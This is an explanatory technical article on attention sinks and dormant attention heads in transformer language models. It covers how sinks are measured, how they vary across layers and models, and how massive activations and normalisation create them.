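# Attention sinks and dormant attention heads in the deeper layers of language models

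## What are attention sinks and dormant heads?

An attention sink is a token, usually the first one in a text, that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens despite having little relevance to them. Attention sinks occur in most language models built on the transformer, the neural network design behind the GPT and Llama families. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In many models, a large share of the heads beyond the first few layers put most of their attention on the first token or on punctuation. Some of these heads contribute almost nothing to the computation, and researchers call such heads dormant. Studies have often inferred how much a head contributes from where it attends, although the two are separate properties.

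### How a transformer layer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, at the first position. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It uses these vectors to predict the next token at every position.

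The vector at each position changes only by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a residual stream: the sum of the token's original vector and everything that the layers so far have added to it. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and the output of a feed-forward block, a small network that works on each position separately. For a single position, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the update at layer $l$ as

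$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ out of $H$, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward block. A component that adds a vector close to zero leaves the stream almost as it was, which makes it a near no-op.

Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives, after scaling, a score $s_{i,j}$ for how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position can draw on later text. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

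$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

The attention weights from position $i$ are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing relevant to move. Lowering all the scores together has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. If all the scores are equal, the head's output is based on the average of the value vectors of all the tokens it can attend to, which may be far from zero. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, argued that models therefore learn to send unneeded attention to the initial tokens, since nearly every later position can attend to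 them. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors don't depend on the text that follows. If the first token is always the BOS token, its vectors are the same in every text.

### Measuring a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, supplied the measure that much later work uses. In a text of $T$ tokens, the sink score of token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$ is the average weight that the token receives from every position able to see it:

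$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}$$

For the first token this is a plain average over all $T$ positions. It cannot fall below $1/T$, because the first token gives all its attention to itself. A head whose sink score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$ counts as a sink head, and the sink rate is the share of such heads in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each:

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \varepsilon\right)$$

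Dropping the average over $l$ gives the sink rate of a single layer. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies this single-layer rate to Mamba, a sequence model with a different architecture, using internal channels in place of heads.

Gu and colleagues set the threshold $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 and acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose the best value. The sink rate falls as texts get longer, and it falls faster at stricter thresholds, so they chose a fairly strict threshold at which the rate was not too sensitive to length, and fixed the text length $T$ at 64 for comparisons. On natural text they measured sink rates of 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B. These rates are averages over whole models, so they don't show any difference between early and late layers. They also count a head that gives the first token a third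 of its attention the same as one that gives it nearly all.

A first-token score misses heads whose attention collects on punctuation, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own analysis. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a rule that compares the total attention a token receives with the average total over all tokens, and cites work that requires a ratio of 1,000. Each position's attention weights sum to one, so the average total is exactly one, and no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink at that threshold. The test used by Gu and colleagues requires a total of 19.2 in a 64-token text. Because their definitions differ, two papers can report very different numbers of sinks for the same model.

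Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention and carries little information for the positions that attend to it. The sink score does not test the second condition, but experiments on the first token support it, since position evidently matters far more than content. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B sequences of random tokens and still measured a sink rate of 91%. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, and the model still attended heavily to them.

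### Why attending to a sink can amount to doing nothing

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so its output is a weighted average of value vectors. If a short vector dominates that average, the output is also short. Sinks often have short value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, although its residual stream vector is far longer because of massive activation, meaning extremely large values in a few channels. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and calls the shortening of value vectors a value-state drain.

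A made-up head shows the effect. Suppose that the sink's value vector has norm (length) 0.1 and every other token's has norm 5, measured after the output matrix, so that the result is what reaches the residual stream. The head puts weight 0.95 on the sink and spreads the remaining 0.05 over other tokens. The output norm is then at most

$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 5 = 0.345$$

and it reaches that limit only if all the vectors point the same way. Most of the 0.345 comes from the leftover attention; the sink itself accounts for 0.095. Now let the head move its 0.95 to a content token and leave 0.05 on the sink. The output norm becomes about 4.75, roughly fourteen times the earlier maximum.

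A head can pass the 0.3 threshold for a sink head and still write a long vector. With weight 0.3 on the sink, the same arithmetic gives a limit of $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 5 = 3.53$, so a sink rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of heads are idle.

Dormancy therefore needs a separate definition, based on the head's output. Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if its contribution is minimal. By this definition, the same head can be dormant on one input and active on another. They identified a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia prose and to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero barely changed the model's error on the prose but raised it markedly on the code.

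A common way to put a number on a head's contribution is the head output norm, averaged over the $T$ positions of a text. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) writes it as

$$a = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \text{head}_t \rVert_2$$

where $\text{head}_t$ is the head's output at position $t$ before the output matrix. That matrix can stretch or shrink the vector, so the figure approximates what the residual stream receives. Nor does any single cutoff for "negligible" suit a whole model. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, point out that an average value norm of 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. They accordingly divide each head's output norm by the average for its layer.

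Their results favour judging heads by their outputs. Across 14 models, they could switch off more than 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, within 1% of the original. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could switch off less than 5%. The larger figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of eleven alternative measures for each model, but a head's output norm relative to the layer average was the best measure for eight of the 14.

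Researchers usually test whether a head contributes by switching it off. Zero-ablation replaces the head's output with the zero vector, and the drop in performance indicates how much the head mattered. Mean-ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts. This preserves any constant part and, as formulated in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), removes only the variation around that average.

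A second made-up head shows why the difference matters. Leave the attention weights as they were, with 0.95 on the sink, but give the sink's value vector a norm of 3. The two heads look identical on an attention map. The second head's output is a fixed vector of norm 2.85 plus at most 0.25 from other tokens, so its norm lies between 2.60 and 3.10 and its direction hardly changes from one position to the next. This output carries almost no information about the text, but the head is not dormant, because the vector it adds is large. Later layers may have come to depend on that constant during training. Zero-ablation would remove it and could do serious damage, while mean-ablation would preserve nearly all of it and do little damage. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with this general objection to zero-ablation,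 with the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream.

The ablation method itself can also distort results. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code for GPT-2 small that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads. The effects it assigned to heads were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation before the matrix (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Huang cautions that even a correct zero-ablation feeds later layers an activation that never occurred in training, so part of any damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

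### Origin of the terms

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 while trying to run models on very long streams of text. To save memory, they stored keys and values for only the most recent tokens, but Llama-2-13B's predictions collapsed once the first tokens were dropped. Also keeping the first four tokens cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5,158 to 5.40. Guo and colleagues introduced the distinction between active and dormant heads in 2024, and treated attention sinks as a sign that a head is dormant.

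### Two meanings of depth

"Deeper" can refer to later layers within one model or to models with more layers. Xiao and colleagues compare layers within one model when they report that Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the initial token everywhere beyond its first two layers. Models with different layer counts usually also differ in width, number of heads and training data. Layer numbers are not comparable across such models either, since layer 10 is near the end of the 12-layer GPT-2 small but near the beginning of the 96-layer GPT-3.

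A trend across models with different numbers of layers need not match the trend across layers within a model. Suppose that in every model, no head in the first two layers is a sink head and every later head is. A 12-layer model then has a sink rate of 83%, and a 96-layer model has a rate of 98%. The rate rises with the number of layers, even though within each model the share of heads that are sinks is the same in every layer after the second.

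## Do more heads attend to the first token as layers get deeper?

In most models researchers have examined, attention to the first token rises sharply within the first few layers. After that, some studies report a long plateau that ends shortly before the last layer, while others find the highest scores in the deepest layers. These differences come partly from the models and partly from how each study measures a sink.

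The observation is older than the term "attention sink". In 2019, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues reported in *What Does BERT Look At?* that many heads in the middle and deep layers of BERT attend heavily to a separator token. BERT is a Google model that reads text in both directions, so it has no causal mask. The same year, Vig and Belinkov described heavy attention to the first token in GPT-2 in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*.

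Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that the attention sink in Llama-2-7B appears after the first two layers, and later measurements agree. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's attention to the first token on Wikipedia text and found low values in the initial layers, then a sudden spike around layer 2. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 92.47% for the whole model, which leaves little room for a further rise. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so about 77 heads fell below the threshold of 0.3. Even if all 77 were beyond the first two layers, 92% of the 960 heads there would still be sink heads. If the 64 heads in the first two layers make up most of the 77, as the spike suggests, the figure for the later layers is close to 99%. On this measure, the share of heads that attend to the first token jumps early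 and then stays nearly flat.

### A jump, a plateau and a late shift

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the sink rate of every layer in six models: Pythia 410M, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The measurements used the threshold of 0.3 and 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. The sink rate starts low and surges to nearly 100%, usually within layers 0 to 5. The surge tends to follow when massive activation appears on the first token, although the correlation between the two changes is moderate and varies between models (0.58 ± 0.25).

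From these curves they divide a model's depth into three phases. In the first 20% of layers, heads spread their attention widely. Between 20% and 85%, most heads attend to the first token. In the last 15%, heads attend to nearby positions, some mainly to the current token or the one before it. These percentages are approximate. In some models the first phase lasts a single layer, while in the 24-layer Pythia 410M the change to the second phase comes at layer 5.

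The evidence for the late shift is weaker than the evidence for the early jump. One of their measures is the entropy of a head's attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. It drops from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. Near the end it rises again only in Bloom 1.7B, the one model of the group without rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order. But low entropy cannot distinguish a head that attends to the first token from a head that attends to the current one, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also computed, for each head, the index

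$$\text{SVI} = \frac{B}{B + D}$$

where $B$ is the head's average attention to the first token and $D$ is its average attention to the current token. A value near one indicates a sink head, and a value near zero indicates a head that attends to the current token. Deeper heads tended towards strong sinks, but some heads in the middle and late layers attended to the current token or divided their attention between the two.

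A late shift could barely lower the sink rate, because divided heads can still count as sink heads. For example, a late head that gives 0.4 of its attention to the first token and 0.5 to the current token counts as a sink head at a threshold of 0.3, although most of what it writes probably comes from the current token. LLaMA3-8B may have such a shift. Its overall sink rate of 99% leaves only about ten heads below the threshold. The last 15% of its layers hold about 160 heads, so even if all ten were among them, the sink rate there would be 94%.

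### Scores that are highest in deep layers

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They averaged the first-token sink scores of all the heads in each layer, without a threshold, while Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B answered MMLU questions. In all three models, the averages were high mainly in the deeper layers. In the early layers, scores started low in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B but were already raised in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result fits the count for the closely related LLaMA3-8B, where at least 22 of the 32 heads in the first layer must pass the threshold if only ten heads in the whole model fail it.

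An average score and a sink rate can change differently across the layers of the same model. If every head in layer 5 gives the first token 0.35 of its attention and every head in layer 25 gives it 0.9, the average score rises from 0.35 to 0.9, but the sink rate is 100% in both layers because every head is above the threshold. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between Sok and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. But they also used different models and texts, so only a study that applied both measures to the same model and text could show how much it explains.

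Individual heads are a poor guide to either profile. *Surgery* (2026), a study of harmful fine-tuning, illustrates how heads vary in Llama3-8B-Instruct with a weak sink in the first head of layer 1 and a strong one in the first head of layer 32. These two heads suggest that sinks strengthen with depth, but Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 98.85% in the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, so only about a dozen of its 1,024 heads fell below 0.3 on short texts.

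### Does the jump always come at the same layer?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues state that sinks appear at a fixed layer in each model, whatever the input. Li and colleagues likewise treat this onset layer as a property of a model's depth and architecture. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found exceptions. They defined the onset for a prompt as the first layer in which at least half the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Qwen3, the onset was layer 3 for ten prompts and layer 7 for forty. It also varied between prompts in Qwen2.5, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1.

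The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the massive activation and the attention pattern can appear at different layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer instead of building up gradually. Under a strict criterion, Yang and Song located the abrupt change at layer 6 in both groups of Qwen3 prompts. The attention pattern, however, appeared at two different layers, in ten cases before the activation.

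Yang and Song also observed that a sink does not always last. They repeated their analysis with definitions that required the condition to hold for two or three layers in a row. A prompt can have an early sink that weakens before the main plateau begins, and averaging over many prompts would blur this into a gentler slope than the slope for any single prompt.

### Secondary sinks in the middle layers

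Attention that leaves the first token may go to another sink. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, studied models' long chains of reasoning on competition mathematics problems. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22, near the middle of the network. After that, their residual stream vectors became much longer and pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's vector, and later tokens began to attend to them heavily.

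Wong and colleagues call these tokens secondary sinks. They usually carry little meaning, draw less attention than the first token, and act as sinks for 2 to 22 layers. Feed-forward blocks in particular middle layers produce them. Primary sinks appear at the same early layer as the first token's sink and persist through the rest of the network. A model can have several primary sinks. In one text, LLaMA2-7B-Chat had them at the first and eleventh tokens.

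In DeepSeek-14B, the first token's average sink score falls and then rises with depth, and secondary sinks emerge about where it is lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest that the new sinks compensate for the weakening of the old one. The overlap in depth is consistent with this but does not establish that one change causes the other. Either way, a first-token score does not count attention that has moved to another sink, so it could fall even if the number of heads with nothing relevant to move stayed the same.

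Only some models have secondary sinks. Of the 11 model families in the study, the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families had them, as did the mathematical versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ. Llama-3.1, Phi-4, Mathstral and CodeLlama did not. The sinks were absent or very weak in small base models and became more prominent in versions of Qwen2 trained further on mathematics. Wong and colleagues grouped the secondary sinks by starting layer and duration, and in most families the larger models had fewer distinct groups. The middle-layer valley may therefore be typical of Qwen models and their relatives on long reasoning texts, and there is no reason to expect it in every transformer.

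Measuring attention to the first token can miss the sink even in a model with only one sink token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, while Qwen2.5-14B uses the first. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses two sink tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring how unevenly attention is spread across all tokens, regardless of which token receives the most. In their models, this unevenness rose with the massive activations much as the first-token sink rate did, so the early jump they reported is not an artefact of measuring only one position.

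### How text length changes the profile

A head's sink score depends on the length of the text even if its preference for the first token never changes. Suppose that, before softmax, the first token's score exceeds that of every other token by a constant $\delta$. Position $i$ then gives the first token the weight

$$A_{i,1} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + i - 1}$$

The weight shrinks as $i$ grows, because more tokens share the attention. Averaging it over a text gives the sink score. The results for three strengths of preference are:

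| $e^{\delta}$ | Sink score, 64 tokens | Sink score, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (no preference) | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The head in the middle row is a clear sink head on the short text, but its score falls well below 0.3 on the long one. The head with the strongest preference hardly changes. Real heads do not keep $\delta$ exactly constant, but Sok and colleagues also found that first-token scores fell as texts grew longer, and fell most slowly in heads with average scores of at least 0.8. The high-scoring heads that varied least with length were mostly in the deeper layers. Longer texts should therefore shift the profile towards those layers, as weaker sinks elsewhere drop below the threshold.

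Very short texts distort the score in the opposite direction. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.18 on a 20-token text, because the first few positions have few other tokens to attend to. This can raise the scores of early layers, where attention is more diffuse, towards those of real sinks. Yang and Song avoid much of the problem by leaving the first sixteen positions out of the average.

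### How the choice of text moves the peak

In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the heads that attend most to the first token are concentrated in different layers depending on the benchmark. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared three benchmarks, setting the first-token attention threshold separately for each so that 15% of the model's heads exceeded it. On MMLU, these heads were concentrated in the later layers, peaking at more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 of 32. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they made up more than half of the heads in layer 3.

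For 15% of heads to count as sink heads, the threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 0.265 on PIQA. At the usual threshold of 0.3, fewer than 15% would count on any of these benchmarks. That is far below the 99% for LLaMA3-8B, but the texts differed in length, and OLMo-2 divides its attention between two sink tokens. Because the share is fixed at 15%, the profiles show which layers have a model's highest scores, but those scores may still be modest.

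Prompt length probably explains some of the variation between benchmarks. The MMLU and WinoGrande prompts contained five worked examples, and the MMLU prompts ran to about 3,000 tokens. The PIQA prompts contained no examples. When Gu and colleagues held the length at 64 tokens, the sink rate barely differed across 17 kinds of text. They tested other models, though, so content could still affect the sink rate in OLMo-2.

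More unusual texts can remove the first-token sink altogether. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B a single token repeated 64 times, its sink rate fell to zero. Every copy had the same residual stream vector, including the massive activation, so the attention spread over all the copies.

In other models, the text seems to change the height of the plateau more than its location. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ranked 20,000 educational web texts by the strength of the sinks they produced, then compared the texts with the strongest and weakest sinks in Pythia 410M, Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2-7B. The two groups differed in the middle and late layers. In both groups, the early layers spread their attention widely, and attention to the first token stayed low until the massive activation appeared.

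### Inactivity measured by head output

None of these profiles directly counts dormant heads. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also selected the 15% of heads with the smallest output norms relative to their layer's average. Each layer's share of these inactive heads was similar on all three benchmarks, and the heads were more spread out across the model. The thresholds also varied little, from 0.435 to 0.473 of the layer average.

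If every head in a layer halved its output, each head's norm relative to the layer average would stay the same. The measure can therefore identify heads with small outputs within a layer, but it cannot detect a drop across the whole layer. Raw norms would not solve this problem, because typical vector lengths change greatly with depth. A better measure would compare the length of each head's output, after the output matrix, with the length of the residual stream that receives it. Without such a comparison, the stable profile in OLMo-2 neither confirms nor refutes the claim that deeper layers contribute less.

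### Which profile holds?

The number of heads that attend to the first token does not generally rise steadily with depth. Llama-2-7B and the six models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured on texts of up to 1,024 tokens fit a pattern of an early jump followed by a long plateau. Several of those models plausibly shift attention towards nearby tokens in the last layers, but the sink rate of LLaMA3-8B barely reflects this. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B come closest to a rise with depth, judging by average scores. In DeepSeek-14B, attention to the first token falls and then rises again across the layers on long reasoning texts, and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct the pattern varies between benchmarks.

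There is much less evidence for larger models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked LLaMA3-70B, Qwen2-72B and GPT-OSS-120B on one GSM8K prompt and reported that massive activations and sinks again appeared together. A single prompt can't show how much the profile varies with the text. In 2026, Sok and colleagues still listed models with 70 billion parameters or more as a gap in their tests.

Architecture can also interrupt a plateau, as in the GPT-OSS models, whose sink rates alternate between high and low from one layer to the next. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this is because the models alternate between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a local window. When a text is longer than the window, later positions in the local layers cannot attend to the first token, so we cannot tell from a low sink rate in such a layer whether its heads have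 useful work to do.

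## How does a model create a sink and carry it through its layers?

In Llama and Qwen models, an early feed-forward block starts the sink by adding extremely large values to a few channels of the first token's residual stream vector. These massive activations stay in the stream through most of the later layers. Each layer normalises its input by rescaling every token's vector to a standard length. Because a few huge values dominate the first token's vector, the normalised vector is almost the same in every text. Each head therefore computes nearly the same key for the first token, and the head can learn queries that match that key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this sequence block by block in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Some models don't follow this sequence, and models can also learn sinks without massive activations.

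### Why the first token stands out

Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention weight on itself is one in every head, and its query and key have no effect on the result. If $x_1$ is the first token's normalised vector, and $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$, the attention block adds

$$\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_1 = W x_1$$

to the residual stream. The matrix $W$ does not depend on the text, so every first token goes through the same linear map. According to Sun and colleagues, this map turns the first token's vector towards one particular direction, which a feed-forward block then amplifies.

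Nearly any token can develop massive activations when it comes first in a text. When Sun and colleagues put each token of a model's vocabulary in first position, 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B and 99.93% in Qwen3 8B did. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them even in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) were still close to their initial values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

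Li and colleagues start from the same asymmetry but describe it in terms of variance. A later token's attention output is an average of several value vectors, which reduces its variance. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ unrelated value vectors, the output has $1/n$ of the variance of a single vector. The first token's output is not averaged in this way. In Llama-2-7B, with random tokens as input, the variance of attention outputs was exceptionally high at the first position and fell sharply after it.

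They then tried to create a sink elsewhere in the text. First, they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. That token became a new sink, and a similar test in Llama-3-8B gave the same result. A token evidently does not need to be first, as long as it attends only to itself. In a second experiment, they moved a token's attention output $o$ further from the average value vector $\mu$:

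$$o' = \mu + \lambda (o - \mu)$$

As the factor $\lambda$ increased, this token also became a dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not have this effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that high variance is the critical factor. However, the failed control, which multiplies the whole output by $\lambda$, increases its variance across texts by a factor of $\lambda^2$, just as the formula above does. The formula also changes the output's direction, by letting the token-specific part outweigh the shared average, while plain multiplication leaves the direction unchanged. The control's failure is therefore easier to explain if the vector has to point the right way, as Sun and colleagues propose.

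### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU feed-forward blocks. Each block multiplies its input by two separate matrices and applies a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, to the first result. It then multiplies the two results element by element, and a third matrix maps the products back to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that for tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU changes almost nothing in the relevant blocks. Each output channel is then approximately a quadratic function of the block's input, because it is close to a sum of products of two linear functions.

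In the few channels that carry massive activations, a single direction $s$ dominates this function. The output in such a channel $k$ for a normalised input $x$ is roughly

$$g_k \, (s^\top x)^2 = g_k \, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $g_k$ is the channel's gain, $d$ is the number of channels in the residual stream and $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. The second form holds because normalisation gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$.

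The square makes the block highly selective. An input whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 produces an output 100 times as large as an input whose cosine is 0.05. The channels share almost the same direction $s$, so the same tokens activate all of them. The ratio between any two channels' outputs is the ratio of their gains, which explains why massive activations keep nearly fixed proportions from one token to the next.

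Li and colleagues traced the amplification in Llama-2-7B to individual hidden neurons. One of them, neuron 7,890, has exceptionally large weights in both input matrices. The first token activates it strongly, while later tokens hardly activate it. Its output weights are close to zero for most channels but large for a few, including channel 2,533, so the strong signal is concentrated in those few channels. Li and colleagues locate this neuron in layer 1, and Sun and colleagues locate the amplifying block in the second layer. These are the same layer if Li and colleagues count from zero.

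### How the activation persists and disappears

A large value stays in the residual stream until a later block cancels it. Sun and colleagues found that the values the middle blocks add to the same channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the activation by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

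They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B contain 72 blocks. The activation enters at block 14, which is the feed-forward block of layer 7. Blocks 70 and 72, the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers, remove it. Converting their block numbers to layers shows a similar life cycle in other models:

| Model | Layers | Activation enters | Activation removed |
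|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 2 | layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | layers 4 and 5 | layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | layer 5 | layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 7 | layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | layer 7 | layer 40 |

In LLaMA3 8B, the last feed-forward block removes the activation, so every attention block after the activation enters still receives it, including the one in the final layer. This fits the model's sink rate of 99%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported that attention shifts towards nearby tokens in the last 15% of layers. If that happens in this model, the loss of the activation cannot be the reason.

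### How normalisation produces a fixed key

Before each block, these models apply RMSNorm to the vector at every position. Leaving out a learned multiplier for each channel, the formula for a vector $h$ is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

In a hypothetical model with 4,096 channels, an ordinary token has the value 1 in every channel, so its length is 64 and normalisation leaves it unchanged. The first token has the same values except for 2,000 in one channel, so its length is about 2,001. Normalisation turns the 2,000 into about 64 and each 1 into about 0.03. This removes most of the information specific to the token, so a different first token with the same large value would come out almost identical.

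In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues found that the first token's largest channel was about 263 times the average magnitude after normalisation in layer 2. Sun and colleagues found that, in the same model, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations varied before the amplifying block but had cosine similarities close to one after it.

A head computes its keys by multiplying the normalised vectors by a weight matrix. Only a few channels of the sink's normalised vector still matter, so its key depends on a few rows or columns of that matrix and hardly changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the space in which a head compares queries with keys, while the keys of other tokens spread over a much larger region. If a head's queries lie closer to the sink's key than to the others, the first token gets a higher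 score almost regardless of the text. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' earlier observation that the first token's key usually forms a small angle with the queries of other tokens.

A head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, varying one setting at a time. With 32 heads per layer, the sink rate rose from 4.1% when each head had 8 dimensions to 46.0% when each had 128. Larger heads also increase the total size of the attention block, so the researchers ran a second comparison with the total fixed, in which the sink rate was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256 dimensions.

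### Delimiters and secondary sinks

In many heads in the first few layers, delimiters such as full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves, though they can also attend to earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues trace this to RMSNorm's learned multipliers. A delimiter's embedding is nearly parallel to the vector of multipliers, so its large values fall in the channels that RMSNorm magnifies. Its normalised vector is therefore unusually long, and heads attend to it strongly from its own position, regardless of which tokens came before.

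A delimiter that attends mostly to itself is in almost the same situation as the first token. The attention block applies nearly the same fixed map to it, the result points in the amplified direction, and the same feed-forward block produces a massive activation. The masking experiment at index 10 supports this explanation, because a token isolated in the same way became a sink.

Repeated tokens can reach this state without attending to themselves. Li and colleagues note that averaging identical tokens does not shrink the variance. The weighted average of identical value vectors is that same vector, no matter how a head distributes its attention. Rotary position embeddings do not affect this, because they change queries and keys but not values. So when Gu and colleagues repeated one token 64 times, every copy would have had the same attention output as the first, which explains why every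 copy also had the massive activation.

Secondary sinks come from feed-forward blocks in the middle layers and do not depend on isolation in the early layers. Such a block writes a vector that points in the same direction as the first token's. Wong and colleagues found that the length of this vector determines how much attention the secondary sink receives and for how many layers. They identified three levels of sink in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B.

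Although normalisation removes differences in overall length, a long addition in the sink direction may matter because it keeps the token close to that direction as later layers add other content. Suppose that a token's vector has a length of 10 and a feed-forward block adds a vector of length 30 in the sink direction, at right angles to it. The cosine of the sum with the sink direction is 0.95. With an added length of 100, it is 0.995, so the next layer receives similar inputs in the two cases. If later layers then add other content until the part at right angles has a length of 50, the cosines fall to 0.51 and 0.89, so the token with the longer addition stays much closer to the sink direction.

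### Does a sink need a massive activation?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this by removing a feed-forward block's output at a single position. Removing the first feed-forward contribution to the BOS token cut the sink rate in LLaMA3 8B from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero, but the sinks remained in Pythia 410M. The LLaMA3 result shows that the sink depends on what this block adds to the BOS token. It doesn't isolate the effect of the massive activation, because the ablation removes everything the block writes there. Pythia 410M must have another way of marking the token.

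Qwen3 has exceptions too. Yang and Song found ten prompts where the sink appeared before the abrupt activation, so the activation cannot have caused the sink in those prompts.

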